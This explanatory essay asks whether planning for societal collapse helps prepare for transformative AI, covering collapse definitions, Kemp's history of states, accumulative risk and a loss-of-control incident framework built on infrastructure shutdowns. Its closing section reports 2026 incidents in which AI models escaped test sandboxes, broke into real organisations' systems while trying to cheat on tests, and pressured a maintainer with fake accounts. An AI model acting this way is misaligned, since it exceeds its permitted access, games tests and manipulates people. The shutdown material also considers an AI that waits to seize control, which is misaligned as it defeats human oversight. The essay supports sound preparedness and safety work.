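# Does planning for societal collapse help or hinder preparation for transformative AI?

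## What collapse, scenario thinking and preparation mean here

Societal collapse is a large and lasting loss of the political, economic and technical capacities that sustain a society, in which many people survive. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers and emergency planners have studied for decades how societies break down and what would let people survive or rebuild afterwards. The field that works on making advanced AI safe is mostly newer. People disagree about whether planning for collapse helps or hinders preparation for transformative AI, partly because they use the same words to mean different things. Writers use "collapse" for anything from a failed government to the death of everyone, and "scenario" for both a story and a forecast.

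### What counts as a collapse

Steel, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change*, sort published definitions of collapse into three families and criticize all three. Some scholars equate collapse with large-scale transformation, which would make a successful worldwide switch to renewable energy a collapse. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined it in 1988 as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity. But the Byzantine Empire sharply cut back its government in the seventh century and, by Tainter's own account, was rejuvenated. Other scholars define collapse as political fragmentation, but Steel and colleagues object that many small electricity producers may serve people better than one central utility.

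Steel and colleagues propose instead that a society collapses when it suffers a "pervasive and difficult-to-reverse loss of basic functionality". Basic functions include providing food, security and shelter, and a loss is "pervasive" when it reaches most of the population. A three-day power cut after a storm doesn't count, nor does the failure of a government if other organisations can still meet people's needs. Anyone who equates collapse with transformation, however, must call the arrival of transformative AI a collapse even if everyone ends up fed, housed and safe.

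*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) gives a similar definition for the world as a whole. It defines civilisational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that global civilisation needs to keep going. The paper sets no numerical threshold; anyone who wants to measure a collapse has to specify which functions matter and what would count as restoring them. The effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, has a reference entry called *civilizational collapse* with a broader definition, which also includes a drastic, extended fall in world population. A plague that killed half of humanity but left governments and factories working could be a collapse under the EA Forum's definition but not under Sienicki and Sienicki's.

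Extinction is a much stronger claim than collapse, since it requires that no human remains alive. People live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so destroying the world's institutions would not kill everyone without some further mechanism. Existential catastrophe is the wider term and means human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. It includes a collapse from which nobody can ever recover. It also includes what Sienicki and Sienicki call permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any real say over where civilisation goes. On these definitions, a collapse that people can recover from is not existential, however dreadful it is, and a severe disaster that leaves most people's basic needs met is not a collapse.

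How long a collapse lasts and whether people can recover from it are separate properties. Greece's collapse after about 1200 BC was very long but recoverable. The palace states fell and Greeks lost the use of writing for some four centuries, but then cities, trade and a new alphabet appeared. The worst case that Steel and colleagues describe for a small island state is an example of a quick, permanent loss. Climate change forces the people off the island, the government dissolves, and no other country lets them in. This might take a few years, and if the sea has covered the island, there is nowhere to rebuild.

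Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, build the same distinction into a simulation of ten 1,000-year futures. Each simulated civilisation uses up a stock of resources at a fixed yearly rate. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random shock, such as AI misalignment, strikes. It then lies dormant for a set number of years and restarts with a set fraction of its original stock. "Big Brother is Watching", an authoritarian future, is dormant for 40 years and regains 15 percent of its stock, enough for 50 years of activity if no shock intervenes. "Ouroboros", a future of repeated collapse and regrowth, is dormant for 70 years but regains 35 percent, enough for about 215 years, so the longer collapse has the better recovery. Blanco and colleagues inferred these values from the story behind each future, not from data, and every simulated civilisation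 eventually restarts. The numbers therefore illustrate the distinction but can't be used to estimate the odds of a permanent collapse.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A collapse scenario is a detailed story of how a society might break down, which planners use to test or design plans. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol (2018) looked for what existing definitions of a scenario share instead of proposing a new one, and concluded that a scenario is a story about external forces, set in the future, that is both possible and plausible.

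A forecast gives the outcome someone considers most likely, or puts a probability on it. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' climate panel, describes scenarios as "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods". Not everyone keeps to this distinction. In a collection of definitions from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, the association of European electricity grid operators uses "scenario" for the forecast state of the power system. The European Commission, in the same collection, uses it for a representative situation that planners select to examine one type of risk in detail.

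A forecaster might give a week-long national blackout a 2 percent chance in the next decade. A scenario writer assumes the blackout happens and works out the consequences, such as water pumps stopping, card payments failing and hospitals running down their diesel. The planner can then check which of these the existing plan covers, with little need for the 2 percent estimate.

Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend treating AI the same way, because forecasts of its arrival differ by decades. They want officials to choose AI scenarios on similar grounds to these planners, picking ones that are plausible, would matter a great deal and lack adequate preparation. They also point out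 that an official who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening has very little idea whether any particular action would change that chance.

### Dator's four futures

Many futurists sort scenarios with a scheme from Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii. Bezold (2009), in *Jim Dator's Alternative Futures and the Path to IAF's Aspirational Futures*, traces its use back three decades. Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, recalls collecting images of the future from government plans, science fiction, opinion polls and students, and finding that most fell naturally into one of four "piles":

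- **Continued growth** is the official view of modern governments, in which the economy keeps expanding.
- **Collapse** covers breakdown from any cause, ending either in extinction or in a "lower" stage of development.
- **Discipline** describes a society that gives up on growth and organises itself around survival, fair distribution or some set of fundamental values.
- **Transformation** is the future in which technology, with robotics and AI at the front, remakes all life, humanity included.

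Dator uses the four futures in workshops. At one in Hawaii in August 2006, organisers led more than 500 citizens through rooms furnished as the different futures, with 45 minutes in each. Dator also considers all four equally probable in the long run. The essay offers no evidence for this, and the claim makes more sense as a rule for running a fair workshop than as an estimate.

The scheme is awkward for thinking about AI because it treats collapse and transformation as separate types and puts AI under transformation. A future in which AI transforms the economy and breaks society in the process has no category of its own. Dator does allow for some overlap, and the essay's reading list for collapse includes Bill Joy's "Why the future doesn't need us", a famous warning about robotics and other new technologies. But a planner who works through the types one at a time can easily miss a future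 that combines them. *The Workflow as Medium* (2025), which applies the scheme to AI, keeps the two separate. It uses collapse to mean a collapse of trust if opaque systems fail, and transformation to mean a society that humans govern jointly with machines.

Other futurists have needed mixed types. When Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, applied Dator's labels to three political and economic patterns for the next thousand years, they gave two of them double labels, "growth/collapse" and "discipline/collapse". Fergnani and Song (2020), in *The six scenario archetypes framework*, derived a new set of archetypes from 140 science fiction films and named one of the archetypes "Growth & Decay". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes the combination that the four rooms leave out, in which humans gradually lose influence to AI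 over years or decades and then a revolution erupts seemingly from nowhere.

### Before AI, because of AI, or after it

A collapse could come before transformative AI, AI could cause it, or it could strike a society that AI has already transformed. People arguing about collapse easily shift from one case to another.

If a nuclear war ended chip production and scattered the AI laboratories, the survivors would have no dangerous AI to contend with. Their descendants would face the problem again only if they rebuilt, so the later risk from AI depends on the chance of recovery and on what a rebuilt society would do with computers. But "before transformative AI" is imprecise. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an AI capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when its effects on society become measurable. With electricity, sector-wide productivity gains in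 American factories came two to four decades after adoption. They caution that AI may move much faster, but a collapse could still come between these stages, and survivors might then find powerful trained systems on intact disks.

If AI causes the collapse, the cause may still be present afterwards. If a terrorist group used AI to design a pathogen, survivors could perhaps rebuild much as they would after any other plague. In a loss of control scenario, however, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Stored food would keep people alive, but the same systems might still obstruct rebuilding.

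Sienicki and Sienicki offer some useful bookkeeping here. Write *p* for the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, *Q* for the chance that humanity, given such a catastrophe, avoids every existential outcome, and *g* for the probability of an existential outcome with no such catastrophe (gradual disempowerment, say). Then

total existential risk from AI = *p* × (1 − *Q*) + *g*.

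With invented figures of 10 percent for *p*, 80 percent for *Q* and 3 percent for *g*, the total is 5 percent. Better recovery planning that raised *Q* to 90 percent would reduce the total to 4 percent, but it could never reduce it below 3 percent because it would not change *g*. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of these quantities, and they warn that the same institutions may support both prevention and recovery, so a planner can't assume that the terms change independently.

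A collapse after AI has transformed society raises different problems. Farms, hospitals and the power grid may by then depend on AI, with few people left who know how to run them without it. Or surviving AI systems may make rebuilding far faster than it has ever been. We can't tell which from past recoveries, because they all happened in societies without AI. The argument that a collapse would give people more time to make AI safe applies to a collapse before transformative AI, not to one that AI has caused.

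### What there is to prepare

Preparation for AI involves several kinds of work. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims that their designers or users intend. Regulators write rules for AI companies, and diplomats seek agreements on limits that no country wants to observe alone. Emergency responders plan for an AI-enabled attack or a system that nobody can stop. Social adaptation means slowly changing institutions, from hospitals to software firms, so that society can live with what AI makes possible.

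Collapse planners mostly work on resilience, the capacity to withstand a shock, keep essential functions going and recover. One way to build it is all-hazards planning, preparing for the effects that many disasters share, such as lost power or food, instead of for one cause. A hospital generator works equally well whether a storm or AI-written malware took down the grid, but it doesn't help if humans gradually lose influence while the power stays on.

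Resilience to AI is hard to measure. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of a country's vulnerability, its capacity to cope immediately after a shock, and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. For cyberattacks, one indicator of coping capacity is how widely organisations install security patches; for biological attacks, it might be the size of medical stockpiles. A trial assessment of Australia found areas to improve, including stockpiling for health emergencies. But Gandhi and colleagues could not easily say whether the country was resilient enough, because they had no defined standard and no comparable scores for other countries.

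The technology these preparations address is no longer remote. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that a leading model at the end of 2025 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. Sarma and colleagues note that this was above an already exponential trend. They add that in February 2026 the AI company OpenAI described a new model as its first to have been instrumental in creating itself. Four laboratories released major models within 25 days in late 2025, and at that pace both examples are out of date by late 2026.

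People who take both collapse and AI seriously hold four main positions on how to prepare. Some see AI as one part of a wider societal collapse and want to plan for the whole together. Others value collapse planning because the backup power, food stores and fallback procedures that help people through a breakdown could also help them through an AI emergency. Advocates of AI-specific work would instead put alignment and AI governance first, because stockpiles do nothing about the source of the danger. A fourth group would strengthen hospitals, power grids and supply chains against any kind of disruption, without writing scenarios about the end of society.

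## The view that AI should be planned for as part of societal collapse

Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks the danger from AI comes from a few people controlling most of a society's wealth, weapons and information, a problem much older than AI. In his view, such societies produce AI, which then makes them more fragile. If he is right, a plan that deals only with AI would leave the underlying problem in place.

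### Kemp's argument from history

*Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) defines a "Goliath" as a collection of hierarchies in which some people dominate others, ultimately by violence, to control energy and labour. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Kemp named three conditions that let Goliaths grow: people depend on a resource that rulers can easily see, steal and store, such as grain; a small group can monopolise the best weapons, as happened with bronze swords; and people find it hard to leave. New Guinea lacked the first condition. It had farming at about the same time as Egypt, but its bananas, yams and taro don't keep, and no state formed there.

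Once a Goliath exists, power tends to concentrate. Capital grows faster than wages, and the rich buy influence. Kemp borrows Peter Turchin's idea of "elite overproduction", in which the wealthy class outgrows the supply of top positions and its members fight over them while ordinary people get poorer. Rulers squeeze workers, neighbouring peoples and the land harder for less and less return. Eventually a drought, plague or invasion breaks a society that would once have survived it. The people in charge often see trouble coming, but they have little reason to change the existing order because they benefit from it and are sheltered from the damage.

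Kemp's best-known evidence is a database of start and end dates for more than 440 states, from Egypt's first dynasties to 2021, described in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024). The average state lasted 326 years, and empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted only 155 on average. Most of these states did not end in collapse. An entry can end with a general breakdown, a coup, or a change of constitution like Rome's from republic to empire. Kemp lists separating real collapses from mere changes of ruler as future work, and the database doesn't record causes, so it can't show that inequality brings states down. That claim rests on a couple of dozen societies that Kemp studied in depth, a separate collection of about 150 historical crises, and other people's research.

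The database does let researchers test whether states grow weaker with age. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer and colleagues found that a state's risk of ending rises over its first 200 years and then levels off. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that age made no difference. The risk would rise in this way if something slowly wore down a state's resilience, but Scheffer and colleagues leave open what that is.

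Kemp expects AI to strengthen all three of the conditions that feed a Goliath. Data becomes a resource to seize and store, as grain was. Autonomous weapons let a small group fight without persuading soldiers, and mass surveillance makes escape hard. Kemp calls the result a "Silicon Goliath" and thinks the world is heading toward one in the short term, even if it collapses later. In the long term, he considers self-destruction through arms races the most likely outcome and a democratic world order the least likely. Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* (2026) reports that Kemp gave first-year students a milder version in April 2026, saying that without stronger checks, AI is more likely to accelerate problems than to solve them.

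### Separate risks, shared causes

Writers who think that climate change, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI have common roots often speak of a "metacrisis". Kemp argues this using the example of nuclear weapons, the only well-known global risk in 1950. Diplomacy that began in the 1980s cut stockpiles by around 80 percent, but states have since entered new arms races over algorithms and drones. Kemp concludes that building controllable AI is useful but short-termist, because the next technology will bring the same danger if nobody deals with the causes of arms races. AI companies fit this pattern. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement warning that AI might cause human extinction, but their companies kept building it, a decision that better technical knowledge alone would not have changed.

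The nuclear example also supports the opposite conclusion. Governments got rid of about four-fifths of the warheads without first ending great-power rivalry or reducing inequality. A shared cause is the best target only if someone can change it in time, and Kemp's remedies amount to redistributing power worldwide. If transformative AI is a few years away, a narrow agreement that holds for twenty years could be more useful than a deep reform that takes fifty years to achieve.

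Jem Bendell, in *After the Alarm*, an essay of November 2025, comes to AI from climate change. Bendell has publicly predicted societal collapse since 2018, and left AI out of a book on the subject because he preferred damage already visible in the data to speculation about future technology. The essay sorts the risks of AI into five areas:

- **Environmental** risks come from the energy and water that data centres use.
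- **Consumer** risks include bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.
- **Societal** risks include mass manipulation, sabotage of infrastructure and weapons that choose their own targets.
- **Existential** risk comes from a highly capable AI whose goals conflict with human values.
- **Governance** risk comes from companies that lobby to escape legal liability for all of the above.

The essay is milder than its title suggests. Bendell regards job losses, AI-assisted crime and large amounts of machine-made content as reasons for better policy, and he recommends "risk management" over rejecting AI. He describes using it himself to compare operations for a kitten's injured knee. He worries most about concentrated power, so he wants AI companies to be liable for the harm they cause. For the same reason, he urges organisations with a social mission to stop using the large American firms and run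 open models such as DeepSeek's on servers they control.

Bendell says little about how AI would bring a society down. He also doesn't weigh a drawback of the advice about open models. A charity that runs an open model itself takes a little business away from a dominant company, but criminals can download the same model, and nobody can then withdraw it. This makes the choice harder than he suggests for someone worried about both monopoly and sabotage.

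### How moderate harms could add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, works out the mechanism in more detail. Most writers on existential risk from AI have imagined what she calls a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work, overwhelms humanity in one abrupt event. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, adds an "accumulative" path that needs no superintelligence:

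1. Many different AI systems do moderate damage in separate places, such as elections, job markets and computer networks.
2. The damage spreads along the connections between economic, political and military systems.
3. The harms make one another worse. Job losses feed distrust, for example, and distrustful people are easier to manipulate.
4. Society gets worse at correcting itself, so that each new disruption does more lasting damage than the one before.
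5. A shock arrives that a healthier society could have absorbed, and failures spread until recovery becomes impossible.

She illustrates this with a story set in 2040, named "MISTER" after the threats it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Personalised propaganda makes rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break in through household devices, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Citizens censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out.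 Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, AI failures spread through hospitals and communications, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The story is a useful illustration, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier harms. Continent-wide blackouts in three places at once would be a disaster even for a trusting, equal and well-governed world. To isolate that effect, one would have to compare the story with the same blackouts in a society that hadn't suffered those harms. Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations of roughly this kind, but the paper doesn't contain any.

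She also answers the objection that past societies collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She argues that today's world is far more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but it is much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since supply chains and economies largely recovered. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker reading in which the harms add up to a catastrophe that isn't existential, and that reading is enough to support planning for collapse.

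### Losing influence without a breakdown

In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described another slow danger, gradual disempowerment. As *Why do we need social singularity?* summarises it, AI systems become more capable than human experts in one field after another. They replace workers and then economic decision-makers. AI-generated content increasingly drives culture. The state becomes an AI-run bureaucracy that is effective but gives citizens no real part in governing. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests without a sudden seizure of power, and people can no longer reverse the change.

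Food, shelter and security may all be better than ever in this case, so it isn't a collapse in the ordinary sense or by Steel and colleagues' test. A planner watching for shortages, blackouts and failing governments would find none.

Kemp's Silicon Goliath has features of both dangers. It too could come with rising living standards, but a small human elite still runs it, so its subjects have someone to bargain with or overthrow. In gradual disempowerment, even the elite eventually loses control. Rules that spread ownership of AI among more people would weaken a Silicon Goliath, but they might do little about disempowerment if all the new owners leave their decisions to AI.

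### What planners would do

Kemp's main proposal is that citizens' juries, made up of randomly selected people briefed by experts, have a say in AI decisions that private companies now make alone. He also proposes data unions, which would bargain with technology companies over the price of their members' data, and wants less mass surveillance, more open borders and more transparent armed forces. Each measure targets one of the conditions that help a Goliath grow. Kemp also urges people not to take jobs at companies such as OpenAI.

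To support the juries, Kemp asked listeners of The Great Simplification to imagine one overseeing Exxon in the 1980s, when the company suppressed its own climate research, or the scientists about to test the first atomic bomb in 1945. He is confident that ordinary people would have refused in both cases. He may be right, but these are thought experiments. A jury also binds only the companies under its own country's law. If American jurors stopped a dangerous project, a Chinese laboratory could continue it, and Kemp's solution is the democratic world order that he considers least likely.

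Kasirzadeh proposes two tiers of oversight. A central authority would watch the most advanced AI development, with international monitoring and emergency procedures similar to those for nuclear weapons. Separate bodies would track smaller harms in each sector and share their data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. For example, an energy regulator might record a few more AI-assisted intrusions than last year, an election authority more faked recordings, and a financial regulator several brief trading failures. None of the three would have cause for alarm from its own figures, but someone who saw all three sets might notice that the faked recordings tend to follow the intrusions, and that public trust takes longer to recover each time.

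The difficulty is knowing when to act. Kasirzadeh wants thresholds that signal danger but leaves setting them to later work. One possible measure is how quickly a society recovers from shocks. Kemp described studies of early farming communities in Neolithic Europe and the ancient American Southwest that recovered more and more slowly before a major breakdown. A monitoring body could track how long hospitals, markets or power companies take to return to normal after an AI-related failure. No one knows whether slowing recovery would also precede a breakdown in a modern economy, or show up early enough to be useful.

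### Whether agrarian history carries over

Most of the past societies Kemp studied lived by farming. According to the website Resilience, the study of ageing states covered 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800, so its data end around the start of industrial society. But Scheffer says in a report from the University of Exeter that modern societies can't expect to be immune to mechanisms that shaped states for millennia. Unfairness and scarcity, made worse by extreme weather, can still lead to violence.

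Kemp also cites modern evidence. A large study of natural disasters found that more democratic and more capable states coped and recovered better, and other research links inequality in rich countries to violent crime and low trust in institutions. These findings make it plausible that unequal societies handle shocks badly, but they don't show that such societies collapse.

Some of Kemp's own figures weaken the argument from inequality. He told the podcast that Rome, near its end, was about three-quarters of the way to the greatest inequality theoretically possible, and that a study of some 48 historical societies found about the same average. If Rome was typical, its inequality can't explain why it fell when it did. Most countries today, by Kemp's estimate, are only a third to a half of the way to the maximum, which would make them sturdier than the average agrarian state. Kemp could reply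 that wealth is more unequal than income, that wealth inequality has grown since the 1980s, and that the trend matters more than the level. The last point is reasonable, but supporting it would require comparing societies that collapsed after becoming more unequal with those that survived.

Kemp stresses how different the modern world is, and he doesn't expect a collapse today to bring the benefits that followed some past disasters. People grew taller and had healthier teeth after the western Roman Empire fell, and wages rose after the Black Death because workers were scarce. Penguin, his publisher, summarises the book as concluding that a future collapse would probably be global, swift and irreversible. AI is another reason to doubt that wages would rise, since scarce workers gain little bargaining power if machines can do their jobs. But there has never been a global collapse, so no database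 of past states can show how one would go. The nearest case is the Late Bronze Age, when the Greek palace states fell along with a network of others around the eastern Mediterranean. Kemp's history is therefore better evidence about what weakens a society than about how badly a modern collapse would end.

### Resistance, and disruption before AI arrives

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that scenarios in which danger builds slowly treat people as onlookers. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe feedback loops that make matters worse, but neglect those that slow a process down or reverse it, as when harm provokes protest and protest leads to new rules.

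Such resistance has many precedents. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly to win rules on AI, and activists have since gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the loom-breakers were. He also doubts that every country would decline in the same way, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers and China's government keeps tighter control of its companies. He imagines politics dividing into "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or independence to it.

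Kasirzadeh has a better answer than Jedlička allows. Her paper describes citizens resisting increased government surveillance, and governments responding with still more. Her diagram of the accumulative path also shows partial recoveries, and she acknowledges that nobody yet knows when corrective feedback could no longer contain the damage. Her hypothesis requires only that harm accumulate faster than it is repaired. Jedlička has shown that repair needs much more attention, but he hasn't measured either harm or repair, and he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

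Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument can reply that AI may remove the means of resistance. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a revolution often succeeds because soldiers refuse to shoot. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect an AI-enhanced security apparatus to hold off a revolt. He finds it implausible that no serious revolt would occur, but most of his historical examples come from times when rulers needed workers and soldiers.

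The objection is weaker against Kemp and Bendell. Central to Kemp's history are the many early cities that failed because people rebelled or left, and part of his fear about AI is that surveillance will make both much harder. Bendell explicitly rejects the idea that technology follows a fixed course and asks citizens to help change its course.

Jedlička also warns that the expectation of AI could itself cause disruption, a danger the other writers mostly overlook. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who believe a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. People who expect machines to surpass humans may strike, sabotage laboratories, rush to regulate or prepare for war before any such machine exists. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when they react strongly enough to redirect the development, deployment or governance of AI. These reactions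 might prevent the expected technology from ever arriving, or fail and leave the existing powers stronger.

Resistance makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but it doesn't necessarily make collapse less likely. A strike that wins new safeguards repairs some of the damage Kasirzadeh describes, but a war between two countries that each expect the other to build superintelligence first could be the shock that sets off her cascade.

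## The view that collapse planning makes AI emergencies survivable

An AI system that has escaped human control still runs on computers, which need electricity and usually a network. People might stop it by switching these off, but that would also shut down the systems that keep hospitals open and food moving. A country that couldn't manage for a few weeks without its networks might hesitate until it was too late. On this view, collapse planning is useful in an AI emergency because it makes a shutdown a realistic option.

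Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) develops this idea into a framework for emergencies. Gruetzemacher argues that AI safety research has focused almost entirely on preventing loss of control, with very little work on what people should do once it happens.

### Gruetzemacher's framework

Gruetzemacher first asks whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". If it is impossible, no response plan can help, and people can only make such cases less likely beforehand. If it is extremely costly, people need a plan for containing the system, removing the threat and recovering.

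Gruetzemacher then separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones, which require no intent. In an accidental incident, for example, many AI agents might compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene.

Accidental incidents call for circuit breakers like the ones that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. These act automatically and reset quickly, because the trouble should end once the systems stop feeding into one another. An adversary adapts, so officials would have to authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Gruetzemacher also counts gradual disempowerment as accidental, but a circuit breaker needs a sudden signal to trip it, and a society that slowly comes to depend on AI may never produce one.

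The framework has three classes of severity:

- **Class 0** incidents need no serious restriction of shared infrastructure. At most, someone closes a single data centre.
- **Class 1** incidents justify restricting some critical infrastructure, such as groups of data centres, parts of the network or fleets of robots.
- **Class 2** incidents justify an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including power. Gruetzemacher expects this to disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, and would reserve it for when humanity is about to lose control for good.

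As a rough rule, a containment measure is justified once the incident threatens about as much damage as the measure would do. Containment also has to last until people have removed the threat, because copies of an adversarial system might lie dormant and restart when services return. If removal takes three weeks, a country with five days of supplies may have to reconnect too early.

Gruetzemacher recommends two kinds of resilience. The first keeps containment possible by using physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence can't get around. For example, people should always be able to shut down a large power plant by hand. Measures like this could make containment possible, though extremely harmful, in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible. The second kind limits the harm that containment does, through food supplies, medicine and spare power capacity. AI safety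 and collapse planning overlap in this second kind.

### How food stores could make a shutdown more credible

The argument from food stores to AI safety has six steps:

1. Some AI emergencies would be too widespread for one company to end, and stopping them would mean shutting down infrastructure that everyone uses.
2. In a society without fallbacks, the shutdown would itself kill many people.
3. Leaders who expect those deaths will delay the order or refuse to give it.
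4. Food, medicine, backup power and manual procedures would prevent many of the deaths.
5. Leaders who know this are more likely to order a shutdown while it can still work.
6. An AI system considering whether to seize control then has less reason to try, because it expects people to shut it down.

The first step is plausible for an AI system that has spread. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". A company only has the authority to turn off its own servers.

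The third step is about psychology and politics, and the evidence for it is thin. In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, Maharaj (2025) similarly doubts that off switches work in practice without AI-free zones, more diverse decision-makers and working human backups, because the economic incentives against using the switches are so strong. This is reasonable, but neither she nor Gruetzemacher tests whether backups change what leaders do. In 2020 many governments closed large parts of their economies despite poor preparation for a pandemic. But people were already visibly dying by then, whereas an AI shutdown might be needed before anyone has died.

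A simple calculation shows how much backups could matter. Let *p* be the probability that the AI will cause a catastrophe if nobody stops it, *s* the chance that a shutdown would stop it, *L* the deaths in the catastrophe and *C* the deaths from the shutdown. Counting only deaths, a shutdown saves lives on average if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose that an AI catastrophe would kill 10 million people, and that a shutdown would kill 500,000 but have a 50 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe. Leaders should order the shutdown if they think the catastrophe is more than 10 percent likely. If backups reduced the deaths from a shutdown to 50,000, the threshold would fall to 1 percent. These figures are invented, but a government with a lower threshold could act sooner, when evidence of an emergency will usually be weak.

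By the same calculation, backups matter less if the AI threatens to kill all eight billion people. A shutdown without them would then be worth ordering even if the chance of that outcome were only about 1 in 8,000. Backups could still make a frightened government more willing to act, but on these numbers the case for acting would already be overwhelming.

The last step, deterrence, applies only to adversarial incidents, and only if the AI system weighs its chances of success. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a system might take large risks if it expected its developers to replace it soon. A more patient system could wait until people depended on it more.

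### A national network shutdown lasting three weeks

Suppose an AI system has spread through computers across a country, and the government turns off the internet and mobile networks for three weeks while the power stays on. Some governments have cut internet access for long periods during unrest, but they often spared the domestic networks that banks and officials use. Here the government can't spare any network that might carry the AI, so the timings below are estimates based on which services depend on a connection.

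| When | What fails | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | Card payments, most phone calls, ambulance dispatch | Cash, radio links, paper records |
| First week | Supermarket deliveries, fuel distribution, prescriptions | Local stocks, paper orders, a rationing plan |
| Second and third weeks | Wages, hospital supplies, chemicals and spare parts for water and power plants | Offline bank records, larger medical stockpiles, staff who can run plants by hand |

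Payments come first because so much else depends on them. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) describes the May 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American East Coast. Criminals hit the company's accounting and billing systems, and the attack also disrupted the flow of fuel. The essay suggests that the company may have failed to plan for shutting down and restarting the pipeline manually. Larger fuel tanks would have helped for a while, but a supplier also needs a way to operate its equipment and record deliveries without computers.

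Three weeks without a network would also disrupt the food supply. Crops and warehouse stocks would survive, but shops couldn't order food and customers couldn't easily pay for it. Gruetzemacher calls food probably the easiest place to start, partly because researchers have already studied how to feed people after disasters that kill crops or block out the sun. Those studies deal with lost food production, so a government facing a network shutdown would benefit more from neighbourhood stocks and a paper system for distributing them.

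Some ordinary disaster plans would also fail. The United States usually sends responders and supplies from unaffected regions to the region in trouble, but a national shutdown leaves no unaffected region. The essay recommends the American military's practice of having three fallbacks for every essential system, but the fallbacks have to fail for different reasons. A second internet provider wouldn't help a hospital if both connections went down at once, but with radios and couriers it could keep ordering blood.

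A government that expected pharmacies and water plants to fail in the second week would have good reason not to start a three-week shutdown. Backups for water, food distribution, essential medicines and emergency communications are the most likely to change its decision, because they would keep people alive for all three weeks. If the power had to go off as well, pumps, refrigerators and heating would stop and most of the preparations in the table would be inadequate, so a country that was ready for a Class 1 shutdown could still be unable to withstand a Class 2 one.

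### The incidents of July to October 2026

AI systems repeatedly acted outside their limits in 2026, though nobody had to switch off a national network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case. During cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. The models were largely trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, but calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

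The breach prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The test instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. One model kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, while a newer one stopped.

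The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in late July. Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that agents took 19 actions against real targets in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

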